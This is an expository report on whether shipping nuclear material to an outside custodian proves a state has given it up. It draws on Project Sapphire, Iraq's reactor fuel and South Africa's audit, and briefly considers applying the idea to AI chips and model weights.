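# Physical Removal to Outside Custody as a Way to Verify Relinquishment

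## What shipping a capability away can and cannot prove

In 1994, in a covert operation called Project Sapphire, the United States moved about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used to build nuclear weapons, from Kazakhstan to American territory. The uranium had been poorly secured, and the move put it in the custody of a state that could weigh it, guard it and refuse to return it. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former inspector, counts the episode as denuclearization rather than disarmament because the operation removed weapon material but no weapons.

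A state that ships such material away relinquishes a capability, meaning it gives up the means rather than promising not to use them. In outside custody, a separate state or international body (the custodian) holds the item beyond the territory or control of the party that gave it up. Besides Kazakhstan's uranium, the main cases are Libya's centrifuges and weapon designs (2003 to 2009), Syria's chemical stockpile (2013 to 2014) and Iran's enriched uranium (disputed from 2015 to 2026). The same arrangement might in principle work for the chips and models behind advanced artificial intelligence. The difficulty in every case is knowing what a completed shipment proves about what stayed behind.

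The chain of custody is the record of seals, counts and measurements that follows an item from its old owner to the custodian. Much of the practice comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats a seal as one part of a system that also includes the container and the way the seal fastens to it. Inspectors have to examine all of these, since someone could remove material through a hole in a drum and leave the seal intact. The receiver then measures the item again. If the shipper recorded 100 kilograms for a drum and the receiver finds 95, the missing 5 kilograms are a "shipper/receiver difference" that someone has to explain.

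### Uranium, centrifuges and the significant quantity

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the U-235 share. The product is low-enriched uranium (LEU), such as reactor fuel, if that share is below 20%, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it is 20% or more. Weapons typically use about 90%. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the slightly heavier U-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in U-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so plants link many in cascades. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an operator can rearrange centrifuges used for reactor fuel so that they produce weapon material.

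The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount at which nobody can exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), one significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained U-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment. Critics cited by Baker think the IAEA's quantities are too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight, so the figure is better treated as a unit for counting material than as a safe level.

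### Removal and its alternatives

A state that wants others to believe it has given something up can also destroy the item at home, seal it in place under inspection, or simply declare what it has.

Destruction can leave outsiders with the least to examine. South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991, and only later asked the IAEA to confirm that they were gone. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, reports that the weapons and most of the records had largely ceased to exist by then. Enough survived for a partial reconstruction. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory transcript of former IAEA staff discussing the period, one inspector recalls spending about four days in a vault matching numbered bomb parts to files. Afterwards the team burned the programme's papers in the desert so that nobody could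 use them to build the weapons again. Kelley's first lesson for future missions is to destroy no evidence before a thorough analysis. With removal, a custodian who has doubts can open the drum and measure the material again. Crushing or burning uranium does not eliminate it. The nearest equivalent to destroying it is dilution, and South Africa planned to blend some of its HEU down to below 5% while inspectors watched.

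Sealing leaves the item where it is and relies on seals, cameras and visits to reveal any interference. South Africa did this with the rest of its HEU, and Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) confirms that it still had a stockpile more than thirty years later. Libya was not allowed to do the same, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Kelley attributes the difference to trust. The IAEA's rules allow any state in compliance to hold weapon-grade uranium under inspection, but pressure from other governments made Libya give up its material.

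Those governments feared how little time they would have to respond after a seal was broken. A broken seal raises an alarm, but the uranium is still in the hands of whoever broke it. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn HEU metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and HEU compounds in one to three weeks. LEU would take three to twelve months because it needs further enrichment.

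A declaration alone is the easiest step for a state to take and the weakest proof, but it still has some value. Baker observes that reporting duties force a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to catch than vague ones. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

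### Correctness and completeness

Removal, destruction and sealing also begin with a declaration, which can be incorrect because it describes an item falsely or incomplete because it leaves one out.

The pairing of correctness and completeness dates from the early 1990s, after Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon by working at secret sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. The former staff in the PNNL transcript remember a long discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, about whether correctness already implied completeness. They decided that it did not. Correctness meant that a state had what it declared, while completeness also required it to have no undeclared material or activities.

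Checking correctness is laborious, but inspectors only have to check what is on the list. They can go to the store, count the drums, weigh them and take samples, and they don't need to measure every drum. If someone has taken material from ten of a store's 100 drums, an inspector who picks 20 at random and measures them accurately has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

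The arithmetic works only because the inspector knows that there are 100 drums. A 101st drum in an undeclared shed has no chance of being selected, however large the sample. To find it, inspectors have to search the country, and they don't have the means to search all of it evenly. They analyse satellite images and trade records and wipe surfaces for uranium particles, but they first need a reason to look in a particular place. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable for this. When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on the quality of the information that directed the search.

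South Africa shows how much a determined effort can verify. In 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the country's inventory was complete, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports the results. The obvious method was to compare the U-235 that had entered the enrichment plants with the U-235 that had come out, but this failed. A former inspector explains in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* that almost all the material was in the "tails", the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which the operators had considered worthless and hauled away. The team's calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, which the inspectors thought poor bookkeeping might explain.

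The inspectors reconstructed South Africa's production history from the operating logs. The rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but it happened to have kept about fifteen years' worth. The inspectors used hand calculators to compare declared output with electricity consumption, equipment availability, and registers of feed and product. Outside forensic agencies, including the FBI, dated samples of the records to check for forgery.

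In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that South Africa's list of its nuclear material was incomplete, which is a weaker claim than saying the list was complete. Six months later South Africa disclosed that it had once had a nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA team had visited the test site in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a corrugated-metal building that its hosts described as an air force store and workshop. It reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. Inspectors later filled in the test site's shaft with sand and cement.

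None of this shows that the uranium inventory was wrong. South Africa had melted the bomb material into ingots and put the ingots on its list. One of the inspectors says in the PNNL transcript that there was plainly too much HEU for a research reactor, and that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself. Still, an audit with unusually good records and a cooperative host produced a finding about the uranium that left out the weapons programme it was made for. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, records that the IAEA eventually concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency drew no such conclusion about any state before 1999.

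### The accounting identity

The problem fits on one line:

**what remains = (declared stock − amount removed) + hidden stock + new production**

Declared stock is what the relinquishing party says it has at the start. The amount removed is what the custodian measures on arrival. Hidden stock is what existed at the start but was not declared, and new production is anything the party makes or acquires afterwards. The identity assumes the declaration is correct. If a listed drum is half empty, the bracketed term is wrong before anything is removed.

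The IAEA's own accounting works similarly. For a defined area inside a plant, inspectors take the opening inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they physically find. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". But the balance covers only material inside that area, so it can't reveal a hidden stock, which was never recorded.

A hypothetical state declares HEU containing 500 kilograms of U-235, or 20 significant quantities. It ships all of it, and the custodian's measurements match the papers exactly. The table shows an honest and a dishonest version of this state a year later.

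| Kilograms of U-235 in HEU | Honest version | Dishonest version |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | 500 | 500 |
| Amount removed | 500 | 500 |
| Declared stock − amount removed | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden stock | 0 | 50 |
| New production | 0 | 25 |
| What remains | 0 | 75 |

The dishonest version has three significant quantities, or 75 kilograms, left. Its shipping papers, seals and laboratory results are identical to those of the honest version, so the shipment cannot help anyone tell them apart. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3% when a uranium fuel fabrication plant closes its material balance. On 500 kilograms that comes to 1.5 kilograms, a small fraction of a significant quantity. Even perfect scales would remove only that uncertainty and would not reveal the 75 kilograms left behind.

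Narrowing the other terms requires other evidence. To estimate hidden stock, inspectors in South Africa added past production and imports, then subtracted past use and declared stock. If the invented state's logs show that its plants could never have produced more than 520 kilograms, and it neither imported nor used any, then at most 20 kilograms can be missing from its declaration. That is less than one significant quantity, and establishing this limit is far more useful than measuring the shipment more precisely. But the method depends on knowing about every plant and every import. South Africa declined to name the suppliers of some of its imported uranium and withheld the shipping documents, and inspectors would have no logs from a secret plant.

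A state that still owns working enrichment equipment, such as centrifuges, can rebuild its stock after the last drum has left. This is why inspectors in South Africa also checked that the stages of the pilot plant that made HEU had been dismantled.

### Why a shipment persuades more than a promise

Removals leave much open, but governments still put great effort into them for three reasons. First, handing over 20 significant quantities of HEU hurts a state that still wants a large arsenal much more than one that has given up on the idea. A promise does little to separate the two, because either state can make it just as easily. Second, outsiders can watch the handover and don't have to take the owner's word for the weight. Third, a removal is slow to undo. Acquiring weapon-usable material is, by Baker's account, the hardest step in making a bomb, and a state that has shipped its stock abroad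 has to take that step again or persuade the custodian to send the material back.

A state may lose less by shipping a capability away than it appears to. A government that wants only two bombs, and has hidden enough for two, loses little by giving up enough for twenty more. Giving up a failing programme is also a small loss, and Kelley describes Libya's as failing when its leaders abandoned it. The size of a shipment is therefore a poor measure of sincerity unless outsiders have some independent idea of what the state had and what it wanted.

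All this assumes that an item cannot be in two places at once, which is so obvious that nuclear inspectors rarely need to state it. If a drum of uranium is in Tennessee, it is not in Kazakhstan. Without this assumption, the minus sign in the identity would have no meaning.

An AI chip, a processor built for training and running large AI models, satisfies the assumption as well as a drum does. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, favours computing hardware as a point of control partly because it is physical and measurable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. The brief adds that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This could help with the hidden-stock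 term, since one manufacturer's sales records would cover much of what a country might have acquired, although chips can change hands or be smuggled abroad after the sale.

Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Sending them to an outside custodian does not prove that a developer has given up the model, because the developer can keep a perfect copy.

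## International custody of nuclear material before Project Sapphire, 1946 to 1994

Governments began discussing outside custody of nuclear material when only the United States had the bomb. In 1946 a board of five advisers, chaired by David Lilienthal, worked out for the US State Department how an international body might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry outright. Once the authority was fully running, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, stockpiles of uranium ore or bomb material, or the plants that produced them.

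The Authority would own the material, but much of it would stay within reach of its former owners. The board wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country had an advantage, which meant that some would be in the states the plan was meant to restrain. Those states could send in troops and seize them. The board accepted this risk because a seizure would clearly warn other nations and give them time to act.

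The Authority's first job would be to find and control raw materials. This would address both hidden stock and new production, since every bomb starts with ore, and a body that knew where all the ore went could work out the most that anyone might have made in secret. The board admitted that a reliable geological survey was a major technical problem.

### When the United States would have given up its bombs

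Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a revised version to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the Authority manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities and own what those plants produced. No one else could lawfully run such a plant. That would have made inspection much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to decide whether it was peaceful.

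Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore stressed punishment and insisted that none of the five great powers should be able to veto it. If the material stayed within a state's reach, how well custody worked depended on the response to a seizure.

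Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty only after the control system was working effectively, with punishments in place. Baruch did not specify whether disposal meant dismantling the bombs or handing them over. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left the timing of the American transfers to negotiation, covering the bombs, the bomb material, the ore, the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the laboratory at Los Alamos. The board also reassured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway, since its facilities would remain on American soil.

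The plan was unattractive in Moscow for the same reason. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and uranium deposits to the Authority while the United States still held the only bombs, and it would have lost its veto over punishment. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. A different order might not have saved the talks. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable.

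Both sides reasonably worried about completeness. The Americans did not want to give up their bombs until they could be confident that nobody was building others in secret. If the Soviet government had submitted to inspection first, it would have had to trust the Americans to eventually hand over everything they had.

### The deposit clause in the IAEA Statute

President Eisenhower revived part of the idea in 1953, when he proposed an agency that would move fissionable material from military to civilian use. Governments adopted the IAEA Statute three years later. It left mines and plants under national control, but Article XII.A.5 gave the agency a limited power to take custody of plutonium and similar material.

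Plutonium forms in a reactor as uranium fuel burns. A state can separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing, and then use it in new fuel or in a bomb. The Statute allows the agency to require a member to deposit any excess over what it needs for research or for its reactors. The purpose is "to prevent stockpiling of these materials", according to the English text reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The agency must return a deposit promptly when the member requests it for a permitted use under safeguards.

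Depositing plutonium under the clause was therefore closer to putting money in a bank than to relinquishing it. A state that deposited 100 kilograms would have less plutonium at hand to build a weapon quickly, but it would keep its claim on all 100. The clause also covered only a small part of the world's plutonium. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, points out that its opening words refer to "any Agency Project", meaning work that the IAEA itself assists. The Statute extends this to other arrangements in which the parties ask for the agency's safeguards, but the clause did not apply to a state that never asked.

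Two decades later the IAEA had still not used the power. By then several countries, mostly in Western Europe, were planning to reprocess fuel on a large scale, and a 1977 article in the IAEA Bulletin suggested that it might be time to consider activating the clause. In December 1978 the agency's director general convened a group of experts to design a scheme for international plutonium storage.

De Montmollin (1983), in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*, reports that the expert group spent three years on the details of a single design. In early 1982 some developing countries proposed a less restrictive alternative, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. The experts sent all three proposals to the IAEA's Board of Governors without recommending any of them. Turrentine (1983), of the US arms control agency, was already asking in *International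 Plutonium Storage* how to keep the concept alive.

A country that plans to burn its plutonium in reactors wants to be able to withdraw it easily from international storage, but its neighbours gain little reassurance from a store that the owner can empty at will. International storage also might not have moved the plutonium far. John Moore, a British energy minister, told Parliament in March 1982 that Britain expected to store only plutonium from reprocessing in the United Kingdom (Hansard, *Plutonium storage*). A British store on those terms would have applied international rules to plutonium that was already in the country.

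The talks did not produce an international plutonium store. The IAEA did not set up a reserve of its own until the 2010s, when it created a bank of low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel.

### Iraq's uranium under Resolution 687

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council (1991) gave the IAEA real custody of nuclear material. Resolution 687 placed all of Iraq's nuclear-weapons-usable material under the agency's exclusive control "for custody and removal", and Iraq accepted the terms three days later. Iraq could not withdraw any of the material, and the arrangement applied whether or not Iraq considered the material excess.

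Iraq had to surrender the material under a ceasefire, with sanctions in force. This avoided the bargaining that had made the earlier schemes fail, but it also made the handover weak evidence of Iraq's intentions, since Iraq had to comply whatever its leaders wanted.

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, falsely denied that it had any weapons-usable material, although the IAEA had been inspecting HEU fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Iraq corrected the declaration nine days later. Thorne (1992) recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the agency's first team arrived in mid-May to find the centre in ruins and much of the used fuel gone. Iraqi staff had moved the fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped them measure it.

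The fuel came from two research reactors, the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 and the French-supplied Tammuz-2. Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive, so it is fairly simple to move. The IAEA (1991) reported that two consignments left Habbaniya airfield for the Soviet Union on 15 and 17 November 1991, carrying 68 assemblies of 80% enriched uranium and 10 of 36%. The Soviet atomic energy ministry confirmed that everything had arrived and was available for inspection.

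Used fuel was much harder to handle. Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takâts (1994), in *Les inspections en Iraq*, describe 76 assemblies in a reactor pool under the rubble of a collapsed building, and another 132 in water-filled concrete tanks at the farmland site, which had no road or electricity. When the tank covers were off, radiation could reach one sievert per hour in places, enough to give a worker a year's permitted dose in about three minutes. The IAEA also had nowhere of its own to put the fuel, so it urged several governments to take the fuel under contract. In June 1993 it signed a contract with Russia's atomic energy ministry, which would reprocess the fuel and keep the waste.

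Workers lifted the assemblies one at a time, washed out the sand and debris, and lowered them into 23-tonne shielded casks. They checked the type and number of each assembly, and the casks received safeguards seals before leaving under escort for Habbaniya. An Antonov-124 cargo aircraft took four casks to Yekaterinburg in Russia on 4 December 1993 and four more on 12 February 1994. The casks then went by road to a reprocessing plant at Chelyabinsk, where Russia was to dilute the uranium for sale as civilian material under IAEA supervision. The United Nations' *U.N. Completes Removal Of Nuclear Material From Iraq* (1994) put the cost at $25 million.

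### Matching the fuel to the records

Fuel assemblies are easy to audit because they are separate, numbered objects. The IAEA knew from its pre-war inspections what Iraq was supposed to have, so its inspectors could look for particular items and measure their radiation without cutting them open. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reproduces a 1997 report in which the agency told the Security Council that it had verified and accounted for the entire inventory of research reactor fuel and had kept it in custody until it left the country.

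Published figures for the total are less consistent. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) lists 39.5 kilograms of HEU in 175 fuel elements, measured before any of it went into a reactor. The table compares this list with the figures in the IAEA's accounts of the removals.

| Fuel | Enrichment | Uranium before use, kg (Albright) | Elements (Albright) | Assemblies (IAEA accounts) |
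|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tammuz-2, fresh | 93% | 0.4 | 1 | 1, as 23 loose plates |
| Tammuz-2, used | 93% | 11.9 | 38 | 38 |
| IRT-5000, fresh | 80% | 13.7 | 68 | 68 |
| IRT-5000, used | 80% | 13.5 | 68 | 96 |

The counts agree except in the last row, where the IAEA removed 28 more assemblies than Albright lists. Albright was recording the fuel that Iraq later admitted planning to divert, which may explain the difference. If the additional assemblies held as much uranium as the others, they would bring the total to about 45 kilograms, and the 36% fuel would add a little more. acamedia.info's *IAEA To Transfer Batch Of Enriched Iraqi Uranium To Russia* summarises press reports of the time, in which an IAEA official put the used fuel alone at around 35 kilograms, which also fits the larger count better. Even Albright's lower total contained about 33 kilograms of U-235, or one and a third significant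 quantities.

Loose material was harder to reconcile with the records. Iraq also had hundreds of tonnes of natural uranium, which stayed in the country under seal. Inspectors expected one batch of uranium oxide pellets to weigh 22.5 kilograms, based on their last routine inspection in November 1990, but Iraq presented 33.9 kilograms. A surplus can be as troubling as a shortage, since it means the earlier record was incomplete. Drums of uranium concentrate from Portugal matched the weights on the shipper's list almost exactly, but 100 of the 946 drums had been painted over and their numbers erased, so nobody could match them to the list.

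Iraq cooperated over the fuel but concealed other parts of its programme. In July 1991, after inspectors had photographed a convoy carrying enrichment equipment away from a military camp, Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It also handed over about six grams of secretly separated plutonium, which the agency flew out that year. Arguments over what else Iraq might be hiding, including chemical and biological weapons, continued until the 2003 invasion.

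In August 1995, after the fuel had been removed, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then disclosed that it had planned to turn its safeguarded HEU into a bomb. Albright recounts that the order came in August 1990, shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, with a six-month deadline. Engineers installed equipment to extract the uranium and cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. The IAEA carried out a routine inspection that November, while this work was under way. The extraction plant was ready to start when allied bombing destroyed it in January 1991, before it had recovered any HEU. Inspectors later judged that the six-month deadline had been unrealistic, but that Iraq might have finished a device by the end of 1991.

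Iraq's case is strong evidence for removing nuclear material rather than sealing it in place. The IAEA had sound records of Iraq's declared fuel, but they would have done little to stop the government from using the fuel between inspections. Moving the fuel to Russia made Iraq's intentions towards it largely irrelevant.

The IAEA also had to determine whether Iraq had any other HEU. Samples from in and around Tuwaitha kept showing traces of uranium enriched to 93%. Iraqi officials insisted that the Tammuz-2 fuel was the only such material they had ever had, and suggested that a disgruntled citizen had planted the traces. The IAEA called that highly unlikely and took more samples. By 1998 it had reported that all of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material was gone and that it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce more in practically significant amounts. It added that "some uncertainty was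 inevitable" when inspectors search a whole country to prove that easily hidden things are not there.

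## Project Sapphire and Kazakhstan's uranium, 1994

Iraq gave up its uranium under a ceasefire, to inspectors who had records of most of it. Kazakhstan offered its uranium to the United States unprompted, and nobody outside the plant that held it had a reliable record of the amount. The operation achieved its main aim of moving the material out of reach of potential thieves and buyers, but it was much less successful at accounting for it. Two years later, there appeared to be about 9% less uranium than Kazakhstan had declared.

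### How submarine fuel came to be left at Ulba

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan, made about half the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors. It also made HEU fuel for the Alfa, a secret class of nuclear submarine. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, the submarine project ended in 1981 and the leftover material stayed in the factory, where staff tracked it by hand in books. The account dates from 2026, when Kazakhstan was offering to store Iran's uranium at the same plant.

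When the Soviet Union collapsed, orders from Russia stopped and Ulba's employees went months without pay. According to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022), Kazakhstan's government was then preparing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which would open its plants to IAEA inspection. The government had no use for the uranium, and states seeking nuclear weapons were showing interest in its facilities.

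In September 1993 Ulba's director, Vitalii Mette, contacted Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, and they met in the office of a hunting-equipment company. Later that day Mette told Weber and the ambassador, William Courtney, that the plant had uranium, but not how much or how highly enriched. In December a messenger handed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". In an oral history introduced by Allegar, Janet Bogue says instead that Kazakhstan's science minister shared the secret with one of her embassy colleagues after a day's skiing. Bogue joined the embassy in 1994, after the disclosure, and was repeating what others had told her, so the account involving Mette is probably more reliable.

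Bogue also remembers that Washington at first wanted nothing to do with the uranium and doubted that it was highly enriched. Kassenova describes a month's pause after the note arrived, while officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea.

### What a few grams could confirm

President Nazarbayev agreed to a technical visit while in Washington in February 1994. In early March, Weber went to Ulba with Elwood Gift, a specialist from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores much of its own HEU at the Y-12 plant. They took eight samples of metal, oxide and uranium-beryllium mixtures. Ulba's analysts dissolved parts of four samples and measured them on site, and Gift took three of those solutions home as well. In total, the samples contained less than 15 grams of uranium.

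Gift (1994), in *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, reports that Y-12 measured an average enrichment of 89.62%, within 0.7 percentage points of what Ulba had declared and within 0.06 points of what its own analysts had measured during the visit. The samples also contained U-236, which forms when uranium is in a reactor, so Gift inferred that the Soviet enrichment plants had used some uranium recycled from reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

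The amount of U-235 at Ulba depended on the mass of the material and its uranium content as well as its enrichment. If a can holds 2 kilograms of a beryllium mixture that is 20% uranium, and the uranium is 90% U-235, the can contains 2 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.36 kilograms of U-235. An error in the 20% figure matters as much as a proportionally equal error in the 90% figure. For seven of the samples, Gift's report also allows a comparison of the uranium content Ulba declared with the content Y-12 measured.

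| Sample | Uranium declared by Ulba, % of weight | Uranium measured at Y-12, % of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Oxide powder | 87.49 | 86.98 |
| Beryllium mixture, powder | 8.67 | 8.55 |
| Beryllium mixture, powder | 21.7 | 20.25 |
| Beryllium mixture, powder | 18.3 | 26.25 |
| Beryllium alloy, rods | 9.02 | 8.85 |
| Beryllium alloy, rods | 19.83 | 19.35 |
| Beryllium alloy, rods | 27.65 | 26.29 |

Six of the seven samples contained less uranium than Ulba had declared, by about 3% on average, and one powder contained far more. Gift treated the results as confirming the declarations. They clearly confirmed the declared enrichment but were much less conclusive about the amount of uranium, because a small sample of powder doesn't reliably represent a whole can if the contents are unevenly mixed.

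### Choosing the custodian

Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, led the team that decided what to do with the uranium. The team considered improving security at Ulba, which would have been the cheapest option at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) reports that the team rejected this because Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep and Washington would always have had some doubt about the material's security. Starr also thought the country's political future was too uncertain.

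Some American officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, which would have spared the United States the legal and practical trouble, but Russia did not want it. When American officials first approached Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, a junior official asked for a share of the money. Vice President Gore then wrote to Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin, informing him of the plan without asking for permission. Nazarbayev telephoned President Yeltsin, who said that Russia would not interfere. Time's *Arms Control* describes the outcome in June 1994 as Moscow's approval, while the Americans involved preferred to say that they had notified Russia. But they still needed Russia's cooperation, because the aircraft had to cross its airspace.

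Concern about Iran added to the urgency. During their visit Gift and Weber found crates at the plant labelled for shipment to Iran. RFE/RL identifies the contents as beryllium, which has uses in nuclear warheads, and reports that the crates were addressed to Tehran but never sent. The Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, which draws on interviews with Starr and Courtney, reports that nobody ever confirmed what was inside. Ulba's workers told the Americans that the crates held no weapons-grade uranium, and the shipper disappeared when questions arose about the paperwork. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* mentions empty canisters with Tehran addresses in the room next to the uranium. Kazakhstan's ambassador to Washington later acknowledged that Iranian representatives had contacted the plant in 1992, but said they had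 not been trying to buy HEU. The crates are good evidence that Iran was interested in the plant, but they do not establish that it knew about the uranium or tried to get it.

The United States had little to gain from the uranium itself. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said it amounted to 0.11% of what Oak Ridge could hold. The Y-12 plant there had also just begun accepting IAEA inspections, so a third party could check on the United States as custodian.

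### Packing and flying out the uranium

President Clinton authorised the mission on 7 October 1994. The fullest record of what followed is the *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a formerly secret summary published by the National Security Archive (2014). Three C-5s, the US Air Force's largest transport aircraft, left on 8 and 9 October. The team had 31 members: 25 technicians from Martin Marietta (the contractor that ran Y-12), a communications technician, a doctor and four people from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency.

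The uranium came in several forms:

- chunks of metal
- oxide pellets
- fuel rods and machining waste made of a uranium-beryllium alloy
- graphite blocks contaminated with uranium
- residues from various production processes

Some of the uranium was wet and corrosive. Technicians emptied the old containers and baked the contents to drive off water and oil. They worked through gloves fixed into the walls of sealed transparent boxes, so they could handle the material without touching or breathing it. They used a portable laboratory to sample and weigh the material and measure its radioactivity. The Moscow Times' *How US Tackled Uranium Transfer* adds that they had to set up this laboratory in a large, unheated room.

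Beryllium made the packing difficult. It reflects escaping neutrons back into uranium, so too much of it in a package could start a chain reaction. The team had calculated safe limits in advance, but the beryllium content varied between batches.

The American technicians repacked the uranium from Ulba's 1,032 containers into roughly 1,300 small cans. They put the cans into 448 steel drums and mounted the drums on 56 frames, eight to a frame, for the aircraft. Accounts of the operation give different numbers of containers mainly because they count different things. The team did all the repacking between 14 October and 11 November, working 12 hours a day, six days a week.

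The total load weighed about 2,200 kilograms, most of which was beryllium and other material. The usual figure of 600 kilograms for the HEU is rounded from the declared 581 kilograms. The *After Action Report* gives 600 kilograms as the weight of the U-235 alone, which is probably a mistake. At the enrichment that Gift measured, 581 kilograms of HEU would contain about 521 kilograms of U-235, or nearly 21 significant quantities.

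The team was ready to leave on 16 November, but bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts delayed the aircraft. RFE/RL dates the departure to 18 November, the planned date. According to the chronology in the *After Action Report*, one C-5 arrived on 19 November and left the next day with half the uranium. Two more arrived on 20 November and left on the 21st. The report's opening summary mentions only two aircraft, but Kassenova also counts three, so the chronology is probably right. Trucks escorted by Kazakh security forces had carried the drums to the airport at night over black ice.

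The aircraft refuelled in the air and flew straight to Delaware, which avoided landing the uranium in another country. Energy Department trucks then took it to Tennessee, and the last of it reached Y-12 on the morning of 23 November.

### The missing 54.5 kilograms

In December 1994, Y-12 staff wrote a plan to open 130 of the 1,300 cans and run about 850 tests on the material, mainly to assess the risk of fire, radiation, toxic release or an accidental chain reaction. Andrews (1995), a staff member at the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, found that neither the Energy Department nor its contractor carried out the plan. By October 1995, all the uranium had left for Babcock & Wilcox, a company in Virginia that was to dilute it. The board's chairman, Conway (1996), praised the operation but told the department that the material appeared to have been "insufficiently characterized" when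 it arrived.

The Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact for the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1995) describes a plan to dilute the HEU in about 24 tonnes of low-enriched uranium oxide, producing some 43 tonnes of a uranium compound for civilian reactor fuel. The department wanted to dilute it promptly so that other countries, especially former Soviet republics, could see that the United States had not kept the uranium for weapons.

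In October 1996 the Washington Times reported that the dilution had revealed a shortage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of the coverage puts it at 54.5 kilograms out of the declared 581, or about 9%. The missing amount would have contained about 49 kilograms of U-235, almost two significant quantities. This shipper/receiver difference was about thirty times the 0.3% uncertainty that the IAEA expects at a fuel fabrication plant.

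The Energy Department denied that anything was missing or stolen. It said both governments had known the quantities were imprecise and had agreed to secure the material first and measure it properly later. Kazakhstan's ambassador likewise called the declared weight an approximation that the United States was supposed to verify. A Pentagon spokesman said security had been adequate throughout the shipment and there was no sign that any HEU had reached Iran.

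Poor records are the most likely explanation for the 9% shortfall. Most of the load was uranium mixed with beryllium, and Gift's samples had already suggested that Ulba tended to overstate how much uranium such mixtures contained. The average error of 3% in those samples would not account for the shortfall, but seven small samples are weak evidence about more than a thousand containers.

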